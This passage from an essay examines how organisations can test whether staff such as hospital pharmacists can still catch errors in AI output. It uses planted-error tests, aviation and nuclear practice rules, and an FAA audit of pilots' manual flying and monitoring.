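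The experiment still does not measure supervision, because participants solved problems and did not have to decide whether to accept or reject finished work. It therefore gives no false-alarm rate. Scores with AI also depend on the model. GPT-4o raised scores by 29 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama model raised them by 23. Riedl and Weidmann found that the quality of the AI's responses varied from moment to moment with how well the person was taking the AI's perspective, so an examiner should not rely on one short session.

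A manager can't work out how well a person and a tool will perform together from their separate overall scores. A pharmacist and a dosing system that are each 90% accurate could make all their mistakes on the same patients or on entirely different ones. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a proof by Peng and colleagues that a rule for combining human and AI judgments generally can't do better than both the human and the AI if it uses only their overall accuracy. The rule also has to use information about when each is likely to be right.

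The item response model suits large studies better than small workplaces. Jiang (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, found that such models can distort conclusions when there are few test-takers or their abilities do not follow a bell curve. The test-takers in that study were AI systems, but a hospital with eight pharmacists also has few test-takers. The hospital would do better to compute d′ with and without the tool for the whole group, and treat individual scores as rough estimates.

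### Rules that count practice

Regulators of airlines and nuclear plants already require people to keep in practice. *Pilot qualification*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, requires American airline pilots to make three takeoffs and landings every 90 days, which they can do in an approved simulator. Those who miss the deadline have to make three more under a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. The rule doesn't require pilots to switch off the automation, so someone who uses the autopilot for nearly all of every flight can comply.

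Reactor operators have to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, but an operator could work all of them without facing a fault. *Operators' Licenses*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, therefore also requires practice at handling faults. The standard programme lists 27 operations and faults, and operators practise those that apply to their plant. They practise 12 of them every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the others every two years, including the malfunction of an automatic control system. They can use a simulator for what they don't do at the plant. Those who do badly in their annual operating test go into an accelerated retraining programme. A plant may substitute its own programme, based on an analysis of the job, if the regulator approves it.

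The reactor rules require operators to show that they can deal with specified failures, which is much closer to what a supervisor of AI needs than a count of hours. Gan and Gan suggest that other organisations copy these rules by setting a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. They would base the minimum on the share of errors that people need to catch.

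Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator recommends practice without measuring it. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a report by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, concluded that the FAA could not tell how often pilots did so. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but nobody had analysed data from the whole industry. Of the nine randomly chosen airlines the auditors visited, only two had analysed how much their own pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions.

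The FAA could not rely on its proficiency tests either. A pilot who conducted them for the agency told the auditors that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid making mistakes while being graded. The rules allowed this, so tests meant to confirm manual skill often measured how well candidates flew with the autopilot.

Asking the pilots would not have revealed much about their skill. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. But when they had to fly on basic instruments, their average score for each manoeuvre was between 2.4 and 3.2 on a five-point scale, where 4 met the FAA's standard.

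The auditors also looked at monitoring, the part of a pilot's job that most resembles supervising AI. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned it. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess it, beyond listening for pilots to call out what they had noticed. Industry experts had better ideas, such as measuring whether pilots detect a change in the autopilot's settings or a deviation from the flight path, which is in effect a test with planted errors. The FAA agreed to define monitoring duties but rejected metrics as the basis for training. A rule that airlines had to follow by 2019 added manually flown arrivals and departures to both training and evaluation, so training and evaluation of hand-flying have probably improved since the audit.

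### Is the test worth running?

The most obvious objection is the time this takes. If each case takes ten minutes, a reviewer needs about 33 hours to judge 200 of them, and twice that to do it with and without the tool. Experts also have to prepare the cases and confirm that the clean ones really are clean. An organisation can spread the cases over a year and test a sample of its staff, but it still has to pay for many hours of skilled work that produces nothing else. That expense is hard to justify for an AI system that drafts advertisements.

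Planted errors can also differ from real ones. A pharmacist who finds every planted kidney error may still miss a kind of error that nobody thought to plant, and the test would not reveal this. The hospital can reduce the problem by reusing real mistakes that were discovered later, though this leaves out mistakes that were never discovered. Scripted tests may also overstate people's skill in another way. The auditors cite a 2013 NASA study which found that pilots' trained responses to abnormal events may not carry over well to the less predictable conditions of a real flight.

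A separate test session is likely to show the best a pharmacist can do. People probably try harder when they know someone is testing them, and they also know the test contains errors. At work, a pharmacist may see hundreds of correct doses in a row, and Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring.

The hospital can plant errors in her ordinary work, without saying which cases they are, to see what she normally does. Comparing this result with her result in the announced test helps to separate lost skill from reduced effort, which the studies of doctors and pilots could not do. If she catches 80% in the announced test and 50% at work, she needs a different workload or more time per dose, and retraining would do little. But planting errors in live work is dangerous unless something reliably intercepts them before they reach a patient. Staff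 should also know that the hospital does this, or they may reasonably feel it is trying to trap them.

Even a good score covers only part of the job. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly, and they treat the ability to intervene separately. A pharmacist who recognises a bad dose may have no authority to stop it. They also warn that standard evaluation methods may not be enough to show whether oversight meets legal requirements. A hospital should therefore run the test on the screens its pharmacists use and at the speed they normally work, and check separately that a rejected dose does not go out.

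The best argument against maintaining a human reserve is that something else may do the job better, a point Gan and Gan accept. An organisation may need little or no human skill in reserve if it can safely delay the work or stop the service, or if a second automated checker keeps working when the first fails.

These alternatives also need testing. A second checker may miss the same errors as the first, and running both on the same planted errors would show whether it does. Stopping the service works only if someone knows the checker has failed. An announced outage is easy to notice, but the first sign of a silent failure may be that the checker starts missing planted errors it used to catch. An organisation that keeps no human reserve would therefore still need the bank of test cases and experts good enough to write them.
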